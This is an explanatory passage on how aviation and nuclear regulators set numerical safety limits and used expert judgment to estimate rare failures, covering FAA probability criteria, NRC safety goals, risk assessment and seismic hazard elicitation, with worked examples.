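A part that fails unnoticed complicates the hourly average because it can stay broken for many flights. Suppose an airplane that makes one-hour flights has a main pump and a backup, each failing once in 100,000 hours, and that losing both would be catastrophic. If the crew tests the backup before every flight, both pumps fail on the same flight about once in 10 billion hours, well within the limit of one in a billion. If mechanics test it only every 1,000 hours, it will already have failed about 0.5 percent of the time, and the airplane will lose both pumps about five times in 100 million hours, fifty times the limit. To meet the limit, they would have to test the backup about every 20 hours. The calculation is therefore valid only if the airline keeps to the test schedule, and since 1982 the FAA has wanted applicants to state the intervals in the airplane's official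 documents.

Some faults matter only at one stage of a flight, such as landing. Dividing their probability by flight length makes airplanes that fly long routes look safer than they are. Since 1982 the FAA has told applicants to judge such faults by the risk at that stage. The 2024 edition of its guidance, AC 25.1309-1B, has them divide the probability per flight by one hour, even if the flight lasts ten. *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B*, an article on the website MathPages, objects that dividing by flight length is meant to hold airplanes with long and short flights to the same risk for each mile passengers travel. The disagreement is about whether regulators should keep the risk per trip or the risk per mile constant.

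The 2024 formula for hidden failures is ambiguous, but the same critic goes too far in calling it "incoherent". It equates a total over many flights with the probability that a part has failed by the end of one flight, without specifying which flight. If that flight is the last one, the result is a usable average of how often the failure arises. The critic's more serious complaint is that, on this reading, two hidden failures that arise equally often get the same figure, even if mechanics find one after ten flights and the other after 10,000. This hardly matters when the condition is itself a crash, because a crash is always noticed, but the figure can greatly understate the danger of a hidden loss of protection.

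The choice of data can matter more than the formula. The FAA publishes probabilities for outside events that applicants may use without further justification. It lists two for flights on which the pilots need a warning that the wings are about to stall, or lose lift. The older figure, from service observation, is one flight in 100, and the newer, from a Dutch study that the FAA sponsored, is four in a million. Suppose a stall-warning system is out of action on one flight in 10,000, independently of when the crew needs it. A crew would need the warning and lack it once in a million flights using the older figure, and once in 2.5 billion using the newer one. If the applicant had to show that this was extremely improbable on one-hour flights, the first calculation would fail by a factor of 1,000 and the second would pass.

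### The limit over the life of a fleet

Suppose a very successful airliner type has 4,000 airplanes that each fly 75,000 hours, for a total of 300 million hours. The table gives how many times a single failure condition would be expected to occur over those hours if its probability were exactly at the FAA's limit.

| Severity now | Function affected, in the 1982 edition | Allowed frequency in words now | Limit per flight hour | Expected occurrences in 300 million hours |
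|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Non-essential | One or more times in the life of each airplane | 1 in 1,000 (for reference only) | 300,000 |
| Major | Essential | Not in the life of each airplane, but several times among a number of them | 1 in 100,000 | 3,000 |
| Hazardous | Essential | Not in the life of each airplane, but a few times among all airplanes of the type | 1 in 10 million | 30 |
| Catastrophic | Critical | Not anticipated in the total life of all airplanes of the type | 1 in a billion | 0.3 |

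For one catastrophic condition at the limit, 0.3 expected occurrences mean a roughly 26 percent chance that it happens at least once. Most people could accept "not anticipated to occur" as a description of that, if a generous one. But three conditions at the limit make at least one catastrophe more likely than not, and if the airplane has the 100 conditions that the British assumed, all at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes is 30. The phrase can therefore be fair for each condition separately even though the regulator should anticipate, with near certainty, that some of them will occur.

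A single condition can also meet the numerical criterion but not the verbal one, because the FAA may accept three in a billion as "on the order of" one in a billion. At that rate, the condition would be expected to occur 0.9 times over this fleet's life, with about a 59 percent chance of happening at least once.

They can also disagree in the other direction. If only 100 airplanes of a type are built and each flies 75,000 hours, the whole fleet logs 7.5 million hours. A catastrophic condition with a probability of 1 in 100 million per hour would have about a 7 percent chance of occurring in that time. It therefore fits the verbal definition at least as well as the first example did, although its probability is ten times the numerical limit. The verbal definition, unlike the numerical limit, depends on how many airplanes the manufacturer sells. The FAA says that its underlying objective is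 for such a condition never to occur on any transport airplane covered by the rule, but that in practice it asks each applicant to show this only for its own airplane type.

The 30 catastrophes are what the limits permit if an airplane has 100 such conditions, as the British assumed. An actual airplane may do far better, because it may have fewer conditions and designers can beat the limit on many of them. The FAA says explicitly that its values do not represent accident-rate goals or expectations. British regulators derived the figures from an accident rate, but they did so by giving each condition a fixed allowance, so the total is only as good a forecast of accidents as their guess that there were 100 conditions.

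### The legal status of the numbers

The regulation requires a catastrophic condition to be extremely improbable. The one-in-a-billion figure is in the circular, which does not have the force of law. An applicant may propose another way of showing compliance, and the FAA may ask for more if it learns that following the circular would not satisfy the regulation in some case. In 1982 the FAA said that a finding of compliance is based on the technical judgment of its pilots and engineers, and that the analysis supplements that judgment. In the 2024 edition of the circular, the FAA still describes the probability terms and their numerical ranges as "aids to engineering judgment".

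An applicant can therefore pass without calculating anything. For very simple and conventional equipment, engineers may judge a catastrophic condition extremely improbable from the backups, the separation between them and the technology's reliability record. The FAA may also accept a calculated probability more than three times the limit in particular cases, because component failure rates are not usually known precisely enough to estimate such low probabilities accurately. It asks applicants to allow for that uncertainty conservatively, so an imprecise estimate should make a design harder to approve.

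A calculated probability below one in a billion is not enough to show that a failure condition is extremely improbable if relevant experience indicates that the condition can occur.

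## Nuclear regulators set numerical safety goals, 1967–1986

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 empowered the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then licensed American reactors, to make the rules it needed to find that a reactor would give "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress left the AEC to decide what that meant using its technical expertise. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Congress created in 1974, now licenses reactors under the same wording. Regulators also use the equivalent phrase "no undue risk", which is no more precise.

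In a 1956 letter to Congress, the AEC said that public safety depended on recognising all the accidents that could release unsafe amounts of radioactive material, making them acceptably improbable, and protecting the public through containment and isolation if one happened. It could not confirm that it had recognised them all, or calculate how probable they were. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), engineers had too little operating experience with power reactors to estimate probabilities, so they made pessimistic assumptions about a few hypothetical accidents and checked that the plant could cope with them.

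Regulators chose the worst accidents they considered credible, such as the sudden break of a large cooling pipe. For people near the plant, the siting rules then set reference doses of 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and 200 to 400 rem to the whole body can kill. Regulators also relied on defence in depth, or several layers of protection, so that the failure of one would not by itself endanger the public.

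Checking a design against a chosen accident was close to a pass/fail test, but regulators' choice of accident depended on an unstated judgment about probability. Suppose they designed against a large pipe break that happens once in 10,000 years and dismissed a small leak followed by two equipment failures, because three things would have to go wrong. If small leaks happen once in 100 years and each piece of equipment independently fails one time in ten, the two accidents are equally frequent, but regulators would have to estimate these numbers to find that out.

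### Farmer's limit line

At a symposium in Vienna in 1967, F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority proposed that regulators judge each possible accident by its estimated frequency and its consequences together, allowing larger releases only at lower frequencies. *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria* (Griesmeyer and Okrent, 1981) reproduces the line he drew between acceptable and unacceptable combinations. Farmer measured consequences by the radioactivity of the iodine-131 released, in curies. He also proposed that a reactor should cause fewer than 0.01 premature deaths per year of operation.

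The line had a slope of −1.5 on a graph with two logarithmic scales, so an accident that released ten times as much had to be about 32 times rarer. Later British papers used a slope of −1, which made it ten times rarer. Both lines in the table start from an invented limit of one release of 1,000 curies in 1,000 years.

| Release (curies) | Allowed once in, slope −1.5 | Average curies a year | Allowed once in, slope −1 | Average curies a year |
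|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 years | 1 | 1,000 years | 1 |
| 10,000 | 32,000 years | 0.32 | 10,000 years | 1 |
| 100,000 | 1 million years | 0.1 | 100,000 years | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 32 million years | 0.03 | 1 million years | 1 |

Very large accidents add little to the average release under Farmer's slope, but under the later slope each tenfold step in release size adds as much as the step before, so the average depends on the largest release the analyst considers. The British analysts assumed one accident in each step and stopped at some limiting release.

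Like the British limit on each catastrophic failure condition in an airplane, Farmer's limit line applies to single accidents, not their total. Farmer expected only a few accidents to lie near the line for any one reactor, but the line could not ensure that. Beninson and Lindell warned in *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities* that people sometimes confused such boundary curves with the actual distribution of accidents. Okrent (1975) wrote the total release per unit of time as the integral of *c* × *g*(*c*), where *c* is the size of a release and *g*(*c*) is a distribution that analysts work out from the reactor's possible faults. Regulators need a detailed study of a particular reactor to write down *g*(*c*), but not to draw a limit line.

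At the same symposium, Adams and Stone of Britain's electricity generating board proposed limiting the risk to an individual to 1 in 100,000 a year. They argued that an extra risk of that size would be inappreciable because annual death rates in England, Wales, Scotland and Ireland differed by more than that. Griesmeyer and Okrent point out that Adams and Stone did not discuss how anyone would show that a reactor met the limit. In 1975 Bowen, also British, defended the same figure for a single facility, even one where a disaster was possible. He wanted analysts to demonstrate it with about 99 percent confidence instead of claiming a lower figure that they could not support. He noted that after a disaster it would be hard to tell whether society had been unlucky or had relied on an analysis that greatly underestimated the risk.

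In the United States, the AEC's staff suggested in 1973 that a serious accident, meaning one that exceeded the doses in the siting rules, should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. Three years later the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that reviews reactor safety for the NRC, proposed the same frequency for an accident comparable to the crash of a mid-sized jet airliner, though the harm involved was very different.

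### The Reactor Safety Study

In October 1975 the NRC published the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), which provided the first method for estimating the overall risk of the water-cooled reactors that American utilities were building. The AEC had commissioned the study from a team under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The team used probabilistic risk assessment, which combines accident sequences and their estimated frequencies into an overall risk.

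An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next. Suppose a cooling pipe leaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. The emergency cooling system fails one time in 100 when operators need it. If the reactor's fuel, or core, then melts, the containment building around it fails one time in ten. Multiplying along each branch gives the frequency of each outcome:

| Emergency cooling | Containment | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year | Outcome |
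|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | 0.001 × 0.99 | 990 in a million | No core damage |
| Fails | Holds | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 9 in a million | Core melts, small release |
| Fails | Fails | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 1 in a million | Core melts, large release |

A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes, and it can supply the figure of one in 100 for emergency cooling. Suppose that cooling fails if both pumps fail, if a valve that serves both pumps sticks, or if operators mistakenly turn the system off. Each pump fails one time in 20, so both fail together 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of the time. If the valve sticks with probability 0.0025 and the operators make their mistake with probability 0.005, the total is 0.0025 + 0.0025 + 0.005 = 0.01. (Adding the three slightly overcounts occasions when two of them happen together.)

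The result depends on what the analyst puts in the trees. An analyst who forgot the operators would get 0.005 and halve the calculated frequency of core melts, and the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake. Doubt about whether an analysis has left out accident sequences is called completeness uncertainty. The branches may also depend on one another. If the failure that stopped the pumps also disabled equipment protecting the containment, the containment might fail half the time instead of one time in ten, and large releases would be five times as frequent.

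Rasmussen's team did this for many initiating faults at two real plants and estimated that a core melt would happen about once in 20,000 reactor-years. The team also estimated the resulting deaths and property damage. In a summary for general readers, it compared these with the harm from other man-made accidents and natural disasters, and found the risk from reactor accidents very small by comparison. The team did not directly address how much risk was acceptable.

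Critics attacked both the calculations and the summary, and the NRC appointed a review group under Harold Lewis, a physicist. In 1978 the group endorsed the method as the best available way to study reactor accidents but concluded that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The group could not tell whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

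An analyst who multiplies estimates and assumes their errors are independent will understate the uncertainty if the estimates share a bias. In the example above, suppose that the frequency of leaks, the failure rate of emergency cooling and the failure rate of the containment could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the frequency of a large release is uncertain by a factor of about seven. If all three estimates are too low by a factor of three, the estimated frequency of a large release is 27 times too low.

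### Three Mile Island and the first drafts

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The containment held, and the expected harm to the public was about one extra cancer death. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, while the *Reactor Safety Study* had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. The accident therefore made risk assessment more respectable, though the Lewis group's criticisms still applied.

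In May 1979 the advisory committee recommended that the NRC consider numerical safety goals. The committee acknowledged that engineering judgment would often be the main or only basis for a decision, but thought numbers would provide "yardsticks" for that judgment. The presidential commission on the accident and the NRC's own inquiry both wanted the agency to explain more clearly how safe it meant reactors to be. The NRC promised a policy statement and included the safety goals in its plan of action after the accident.

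The advisory committee sent the NRC a trial set of goals in October 1980. For most risks it proposed an upper limit that no plant should exceed and a lower level to aim for. It wanted a large-scale fuel melt to happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. It doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that a plant was much safer than that, because earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures complicated the analysis. It therefore proposed a separate limit on the chance of a large release once the fuel had melted, so that a plant could not meet the goals only by preventing melts.

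The committee also proposed limits on the total harm to society. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, slightly more than a large plant generates in a year. For the same output from a nuclear plant, it proposed a maximum of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than two. The limits on early deaths were five times stricter, and deaths in one large accident counted somewhat more than the same number spread over small accidents. If a plant met these limits, its owner would still have to make improvements that cost less than $1 million per cancer death averted or $5 million per early death averted.

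Others disagreed about how strict the numbers should be. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, also chose 1 in 10,000 reactor-years for serious core damage, but it valued safety improvements at only $100 per person-rem, which it considered equivalent to $1 million per life saved. A person-rem is one rem received by one person, and doses are added across everyone exposed. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, proposed an upper limit on individual risk of 1 in 10,000 a year and a design target of 1 in 100 million. He intended the gap to absorb the uncertainty in the estimates.

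The NRC held two workshops in 1981 and published a draft policy in February 1982. The draft had two goals in words: that nuclear plants should not add significantly to anybody's risk, and that the risk to society should be as low as reasonably achievable and no worse than that of competing ways to generate electricity. Four numbers supported them:

- The risk of prompt death from a reactor accident, for people near the plant, should not exceed 0.1 percent of their risk of prompt death from other accidents.
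- Their risk of death from cancer caused by reactor accidents should not exceed 0.1 percent of their cancer risk from all other causes.
- A large-scale core melt should normally happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years.
- The benefit of reducing risk further should be weighed against its cost at $1,000 per person-rem.

The NRC's figure of $1,000 per person-rem was ten times the trade association's, and the difference could decide what a plant had to install. An improvement that cost $5 million and prevented 10,000 person-rem would be worth $10 million at the NRC's figure but $1 million at the association's.

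### The trial period and the 1986 policy

In March 1983 the NRC adopted a revised version of its safety goals for a two-year trial. The revision dropped the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable" and restricted the cost-benefit figure mainly to plants that failed one of the other objectives. During the trial, the staff could not use the goals to license plants, and nobody could litigate them in the NRC's hearings. A plant still qualified for a license by complying with the existing regulations.

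The staff compared the goals with several past regulatory decisions and found the decisions generally consistent with them. The NRC reports that this finding depended on how the staff applied the goals, treated uncertainty and weighed factors outside them. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the goals worked, since evaluators who made different choices might have found less agreement. The advisory committee supported keeping the health objectives, but in 1986 it complained that the staff had given too little guidance on allowing for uncertainty. It also worried that cost-benefit calculations would come to dominate safety decisions.

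The Commission approved a final policy in June 1986 (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1986) and issued it in August. The policy kept the two qualitative goals and the two health objectives but dropped the core-melt frequency and the $1,000 figure. It also proposed, for further study by the staff, that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years.

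The Commission replaced the core-melt number with the aim of providing "reasonable assurance" that no US plant would have a severe core damage accident. Read literally, this aim was stricter than the number. If 100 reactors each ran for 40 years with a one in 10,000 chance of a core melt each year, the expected number of melts would be 0.4, and the chance of at least one would be about 33 percent. The NRC later brought back one in 10,000 as a working benchmark for core damage.

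### Calculating the health objectives

Around 1980, about 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer. Taking 0.1 percent of each gives the quantitative health objectives as annual risks:

- Prompt death: 0.0005 × 0.001 = 0.0000005, or 5 in 10 million a year.
- Death from cancer: 0.002 × 0.001 = 0.000002, or 2 in a million a year.

The objective for prompt death applies to the average person living within a mile of the plant's boundary. To compare it with the event tree, suppose that a large release would promptly kill one in 20 of these people. The leak in the example causes a large release once in a million years, so each neighbour's risk from it is 0.000001 × 0.05, or 5 in 100 million a year. That is a tenth of the objective, which is the most the advisory committee thought any single issue or accident should contribute. If the containment failed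 half the time, the risk from the same leak would be half the objective.

The 1983 version averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles, and the final policy reduced the distance to 10 miles. Including people farther away lowers the average. For example, if 100,000 people within 10 miles each had a risk of 4 in a million, and 2.4 million people between 10 and 50 miles away each had a risk of 0.5 in a million, the 50-mile average would be about 0.64 in a million, which would meet the objective. The 10-mile average would be 4 in a million, twice the permitted level.

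Regulators can judge whether a plant meets the cancer objective only by relying on a risk assessment, because the objective allows too few added deaths to detect by counting. Among 100,000 people, other causes would produce about 200 cancer deaths a year, and that number would vary by about 14 from year to year by chance alone. The objective allows the plant to add 0.2 deaths a year. The Commission intended the limit to be this low and said that the added risk would be a small fraction of the normal variation. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001), a revision proposed by the NRC's staff, kept that passage.

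Because both objectives are percentages of other risks, they change when those risks do. If other accidental deaths rose by half, the permitted risk of prompt death from a reactor would also rise by half. Both objectives also limit the risk to individuals. As the advisory committee pointed out in 1985, the cancer objective does not depend on how many people a plant affects. A plant with a million neighbours can satisfy it while causing ten times as many expected deaths as a plant with 100,000. The final policy set no numerical limit on total deaths comparable to the committee's 1980 limits, and none on contamination of land or water, for which the committee had been unable to justify a limit.

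### Goals, estimates and judgment

The policy was not a regulation, and the Commission said the goals did not replace its regulations or serve as the sole basis for a licensing decision. A plant whose estimated risk exceeded an objective could still meet the legal test of adequate protection, and a plant below the objective still had to comply with every rule. The Commission believed its existing rules already ensured adequate protection, and it wanted the goals mainly to judge whether those rules were good enough. It also said that a risk above 0.1 percent would not necessarily be a significant addition. In 2000 the Commissioners told the staff to make the status of the goals explicit, and Travers added the sentence "The safety goals are not limits, but goals" to the proposed revision.

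The Commission chose to compare the objectives with mean estimates, which average the values an analyst considers possible, weighted by their probability. A mean can be much higher than the most likely value. Suppose an analyst is 90 percent sure that a plant's core-melt frequency is 1 in 100,000 but sees a 10 percent chance that it is 1 in 1,000. The mean is 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.001, or about 1 in 9,200. The plant would narrowly miss a goal of 1 in 10,000, although the analyst thinks it is probably ten times better than that. The mean is therefore more cautious than a best guess, but only if the analyst includes the unfavourable possibility, and it cannot account for accident sequences that nobody has thought of.

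The Commission therefore told its staff to examine the physical assumptions behind the largest uncertainties and to balance the calculations with other engineering arguments. Some of these uncertainties existed because nobody had direct experience of severe accidents. The Commission had written in its 1982 draft that the numbers should aid professional judgment and not replace it with mathematical formulas. The NRC soon asked panels of experts to estimate some of the missing probabilities.

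The Commission left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of the goals because, it said in 1983, there was no basis for measuring those risks. It said it would do everything necessary to keep them very low. A fault tree for accidents can use the failure records of pumps and valves, and the analyst can often argue that two pumps fail independently. But an attacker who understands the plant can disable both at once, and can choose a moment when the containment is already weakened. Because the health objectives cover only accidents, a plant can meet both of them whatever its risk from a deliberate attack.

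## Expert judgment is organised to estimate rare nuclear events, 1984–2026

A probabilistic risk assessment needs a probability for every branch of its trees. Plant staff test pumps and valves often enough for analysts to count the failures, but some branches have no such data. In the 1980s, for example, analysts could not count how often molten fuel burns through the steel shell around a boiling-water reactor, because no commercial reactor of that type had melted. Accidents elsewhere were only a partial guide, since reactors differ in layout, size and containment strength. According to *Expert opinion in risk analysis*, many questions about such events could not be settled at the time because the events were so rare or severe, and the people who had studied them had the best available information.

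The experts had not seen the events they were asked to estimate. They had small-scale experiments, computer simulations, records of milder accidents and an understanding of the physics, and had to judge how far each applied to a full-sized plant. Earlier risk analysts had also used such judgments, but less formally. After critics attacked that practice, the NRC adopted structured expert elicitation, a documented procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probability judgments. The procedure also let the NRC analyse uncertainty comprehensively, which *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150* says the Reactor Safety Study had not done.

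### The five-plant study

NUREG-1150, the NRC's *Severe Accident Risks*, covers five American plants: Surry, Zion, Sequoyah, Peach Bottom and Grand Gulf. The NRC published a first draft in February 1987. *Eliciting probabilities from experts in complex technical problems* reports that the project had relied mainly on its own staff and other in-house experts for that draft, and that peer reviewers strongly criticised the results. The project team then started again with about 40 experts from universities, consulting firms and national laboratories, who gave roughly 1,000 probability distributions. Two review committees were generally positive about the second draft, and the NRC issued the final report in December 1990.

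Because the analysts could not put every question to a panel, they chose quantities that were very uncertain, mattered to the risk, and had no widely accepted data. Examples include how badly the seals on a cooling pump would leak, how much hydrogen the damaged fuel would produce, and how much radioactive iodine would escape late in an accident. The experts could add or drop issues. The NRC set up seven panels of three to ten people from industry, universities, and the agency and its contractors so that no one perspective would dominate.

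Specialists in decision analysis then trained the experts to express what they knew as probabilities. People asked for a range they are 90 percent sure contains an answer tend to give one that is too narrow, so the experts practised on almanac questions with known answers and saw how often they were wrong.

The analysts also broke hard questions into easier ones. Few people can judge the probability that a containment fails when the reactor vessel bursts, but one panel could estimate the peak pressure and another the pressure that the building would withstand. For example, the first panel might give a 70 percent chance of a peak of 4 atmospheres, 25 percent of 7 and 5 percent of 10. The second might give a 10 percent chance that the building fails at 6 atmospheres, 60 percent at 9 and 30 percent at 12. The building would then always survive a peak of 4, but would fail 10 percent of the time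 at 7 and 70 percent of the time at 10. The probability of failure is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.7, or 6 percent, which neither panel had to estimate directly. More than half of it comes from the highest pressure, which the first panel thought unlikely.

After several days of presentations, the experts had one to four months to gather evidence and run their own calculations. They then met again to discuss their methods, which often changed their preliminary views, but they did not share their probabilities because people in a group tend to conform. Each expert gave those probabilities in a private interview with two analysts, one trained in elicitation and one who knew the subject. The analysts averaged the panel's answers with equal weights, citing studies in which this method had worked best, and each expert checked the written record of their own judgments. *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks*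 (Harper, Breeding and colleagues, 1990) contains part of this record for the panel on events inside the reactor vessel.

To combine the uncertainties, the analysts calculated the risk about 200 times for each plant, drawing a different set of values from the distributions each time. They divided each distribution into equally probable slices and sampled from every slice, so that a few hundred runs covered its whole range. This produced a spread of possible risks for each plant, which the NRC said was subjective because many of the inputs were subjective.

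It was also incomplete, because the analysts had a fixed amount of computer time and left out uncertainty about how a release would affect the population. They had chosen the issues partly from earlier risk assessments, so a danger that earlier analysts had overlooked could easily be left out again. Training and private interviews make experts' answers more honest and careful, but they don't make up for questions the experts were never asked.

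### Two answers about the same earthquakes

A large earthquake struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886. The US Geological Survey later told the NRC that it had reconsidered the likelihood of a similar earthquake there or elsewhere along the eastern seaboard, where many nuclear plants stand. In the mid-1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the NRC, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) each set out to estimate the earthquake hazard at plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains. Both relied on experts because large earthquakes are so rare in the region that its short historical record is little help in estimating their frequency.

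The Livermore and EPRI studies agreed closely on which sites were more dangerous. But Livermore's figures for the yearly chance of strong shaking were consistently higher, often much higher. A National Research Council panel that later reviewed the attempt to learn from the episode wrote that the two sets of mean estimates had differed by orders of magnitude. Livermore's experts also disagreed among themselves more than EPRI's did. An arithmetic mean of such widely scattered numbers depends mostly on the largest, so the disagreement raised Livermore's means more than its medians.

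In 1987 Livermore found that the discrepancy arose because the groups had counted earthquakes above different minimum sizes, used different models of how shaking weakens with distance, and treated local ground conditions differently. The National Research Council panel objected that this explained why the answers differed but not why competent analysts had chosen such different inputs. *Basis For Recommendations* (1992), part of a Department of Energy standard for its own facilities, summarised the investigations up to then. The standard told risk analysts to use each group's curves separately and to rely on the results only for comparisons.

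Later work at Livermore traced the gap to how the groups had questioned their experts. After the researchers corrected for this, the means differed by only small factors.

A simple example shows how the form of a question can do this. Seismologists usually describe a region's earthquakes with a line on a graph, defined by the rate at one magnitude and a slope that shows how much rarer larger earthquakes are. Suppose a seismologist is sure that earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more happen once in ten years, and thinks that each further step in magnitude makes them about ten times rarer, though the slope could be 20 percent steeper or shallower. Starting from magnitude 5, earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more happen once in 400 to 2,500 years. But an interviewer who starts the line at magnitude 0, fixes the rate there at the seismologist's best estimate, and varies only the slope will get once in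 40 to 25,000 years. The seismologist's beliefs haven't changed, but the ratio between the highest and lowest rates is a hundred times larger, and the average of those two rates is almost nine times higher.

### The SSHAC guidance

The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI appointed the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), seven specialists under Robert Budnitz, to resolve the differences between the two studies. Once Livermore had explained most of the gap, the sponsors instead asked the committee for general guidance clear enough that different organisations working independently would get comparable results.

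Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, concluded that hazard studies differed more because of procedure than because of technical disagreement, so they defined the roles in a study. A technical integrator evaluates the evidence and builds the model, while a technical facilitator/integrator leads a panel of experts through the same work. Either one had to represent the range of views that the informed technical community would hold if its members had studied the problem themselves. A survey of seismologists would not provide this, since most would not have examined the particular site.

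Kammerer and Ake wrote more practical guidance in 2012, after several large studies. The current version, NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, was published in 2018 as NUREG-2213. It aims to capture the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range runs to the upper and lower limits. The change of wording shifts the focus from what scientists believe to what the evidence can support, so a model does not qualify merely because it is popular.

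The committee's four study levels differ in how many people take part and how they interact:

| Level | Who builds the model | Contact with other experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small technical team | Mainly through published work and existing data |
| 2 | A small technical team | The team also consults outside specialists |
| 3 | A larger technical team | Specialists present data and defend rival models at formal workshops |
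| 4 | Several separate experts or teams, led by a facilitator | Formal workshops, with the evaluators also challenging one another |

At every level, independent reviewers follow the work as it proceeds and write a closing letter. Cost and effort increase most between levels 2 and 3. The NRC regards levels 3 and 4 as giving regulators equivalent confidence.

A level 3 study has three workshops. At the first, the team identifies the important issues and the available data. At the second, scientists who favour particular models, called proponents, argue for them and take questions from the team. At the third, the reviewers challenge the team's draft. Unlike proponents, team members must judge all the models impartially. The 1990 study's panels had also read and discussed evidence before giving their answers, but the NRC contrasts its process with "classical expert elicitation", which it says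 treats experts as people who already know the answer.

The guidelines include precautions against anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one hears. Early in a project, analysts may show the team which assumptions matter, but they should divide the results by a reference value so that nobody sees the actual strength of shaking. If a utility has already chosen a reactor certified for a certain level of shaking, the experts should not learn midway whether their model's results exceed that level. The team should also avoid writing up its preliminary models in detail, since people grow reluctant to abandon work they have documented.

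Team members give each credible model a weight and calculate the hazard for every combination. They must leave out models they consider indefensible rather than include them with a token weight to look inclusive. Unlikely high values raise a mean so much that a token weight of 5 percent for a model that puts the hazard 100 times higher would make the mean about six times the team's own estimate.

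According to the guidelines, no quantitative test can show that a study has captured the right range, and the process would be unnecessary if one existed. Confidence has to come from following the process faithfully and from the reviewers' agreement that the team did so. The guidelines call this confidence "regulatory assurance" and distinguish it from "reasonable assurance", the NRC's term for compliance with its regulations. Even a study that follows the process completely is not guaranteed to be accepted by a regulator.

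Utilities and governments have used the method widely anyway. The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI spent $7 million on a new model of earthquake sources for the central and eastern United States, according to Power Magazine's *Heed New Seismic Model, NRC Tells Nuclear Plants in Central, Eastern U.S.* It replaced the models in use since the late 1980s and applied to 96 of the country's 104 commercial reactors. *Central and Eastern United States seismic source characterization for nuclear facilities* documents the project, a level 3 study that ran from April 2008 to December 2011. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the NRC required every operating American plant to reassess its earthquake hazard, and the owners did so with level 3 studies. Teams have also applied the process in Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan. In 2021 the NRC published a smaller level 2 study of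 how local ground changes the shaking. Seismologists are now debating whether new reactors could be licensed using a scaled-back study that starts from the US Geological Survey's national hazard model.

### Arithmetic and geometric means

However carefully analysts question a panel, they still have to turn several answers into one. Suppose that three experts estimate the yearly frequency of a pipe break at 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. The arithmetic mean adds the three and divides by three:

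(0.0001 + 0.00001 + 0.0000001) ÷ 3 = 0.0000367, or about 3.7 in 100,000.

The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root:

(0.0001 × 0.00001 × 0.0000001)^(1/3) = 0.00000464, or about 4.6 in a million.

The arithmetic mean is eight times higher. With a limit of 1 in 100,000, the pipe would fail by the arithmetic mean and pass by the other average, although both use the same expert estimates.

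A single very low estimate can greatly reduce the geometric mean but barely changes the arithmetic mean. If the most optimistic expert had said 1 in 10 billion, the geometric mean would fall to a tenth of its value. The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the most pessimistic expert. Without that person's estimate, it would drop from 3.7 in 100,000 to about 5 in a million.

Both the arithmetic and geometric means have a reasonable justification. If each expert has a one in three chance of being right, the arithmetic mean is the expected frequency, which is needed to calculate expected harm. The geometric mean is closer to what a typical panel member thinks. It treats the answers as noisy estimates of one quantity, where an estimate ten times too high balances one ten times too low. A regulator who wants to allow for the pessimist being right should prefer the arithmetic mean, although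 it lets one person set the result.

The NRC faced this problem in its pipe-break study, NUREG-1829, which Robert Tregoning, Lee Abramson and Paul Scott published in 2008. The agency was considering whether plants still had to be designed in full for the sudden break of their largest pipe, and needed to know how the frequency of breaks fell as they got bigger. Large breaks had never occurred at a commercial plant, so a panel of twelve experts combined the record of small leaks and cracks with calculations of how cracks grow. The study's main results used geometric means and were close to the panel's median. Arithmetic averaging gave significantly higher estimates. The study does not recommend one set of frequencies for every application, so its users have to choose an averaging method as well as a frequency.

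### Weighting experts by their record

Giving every expert equal weight assumes that nobody can tell in advance whose answers will be best. Where organisers give each interest group the same number of seats, it also serves as a kind of fair representation. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who developed his method at Delft University of Technology and published it in book form in 1991, proposed testing the experts first. The method gives more weight to those who do well on questions with known answers and can give the others none.

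These questions come from the experts' own field. An engineer might estimate the results of completed experiments that she has not seen. For each result, she gives three figures that she thinks the true value has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance, respectively, of falling below. These figures divide the possible values into four ranges. If she is well calibrated, 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true values will fall in these ranges over many questions. With 20 questions, the ideal counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1.

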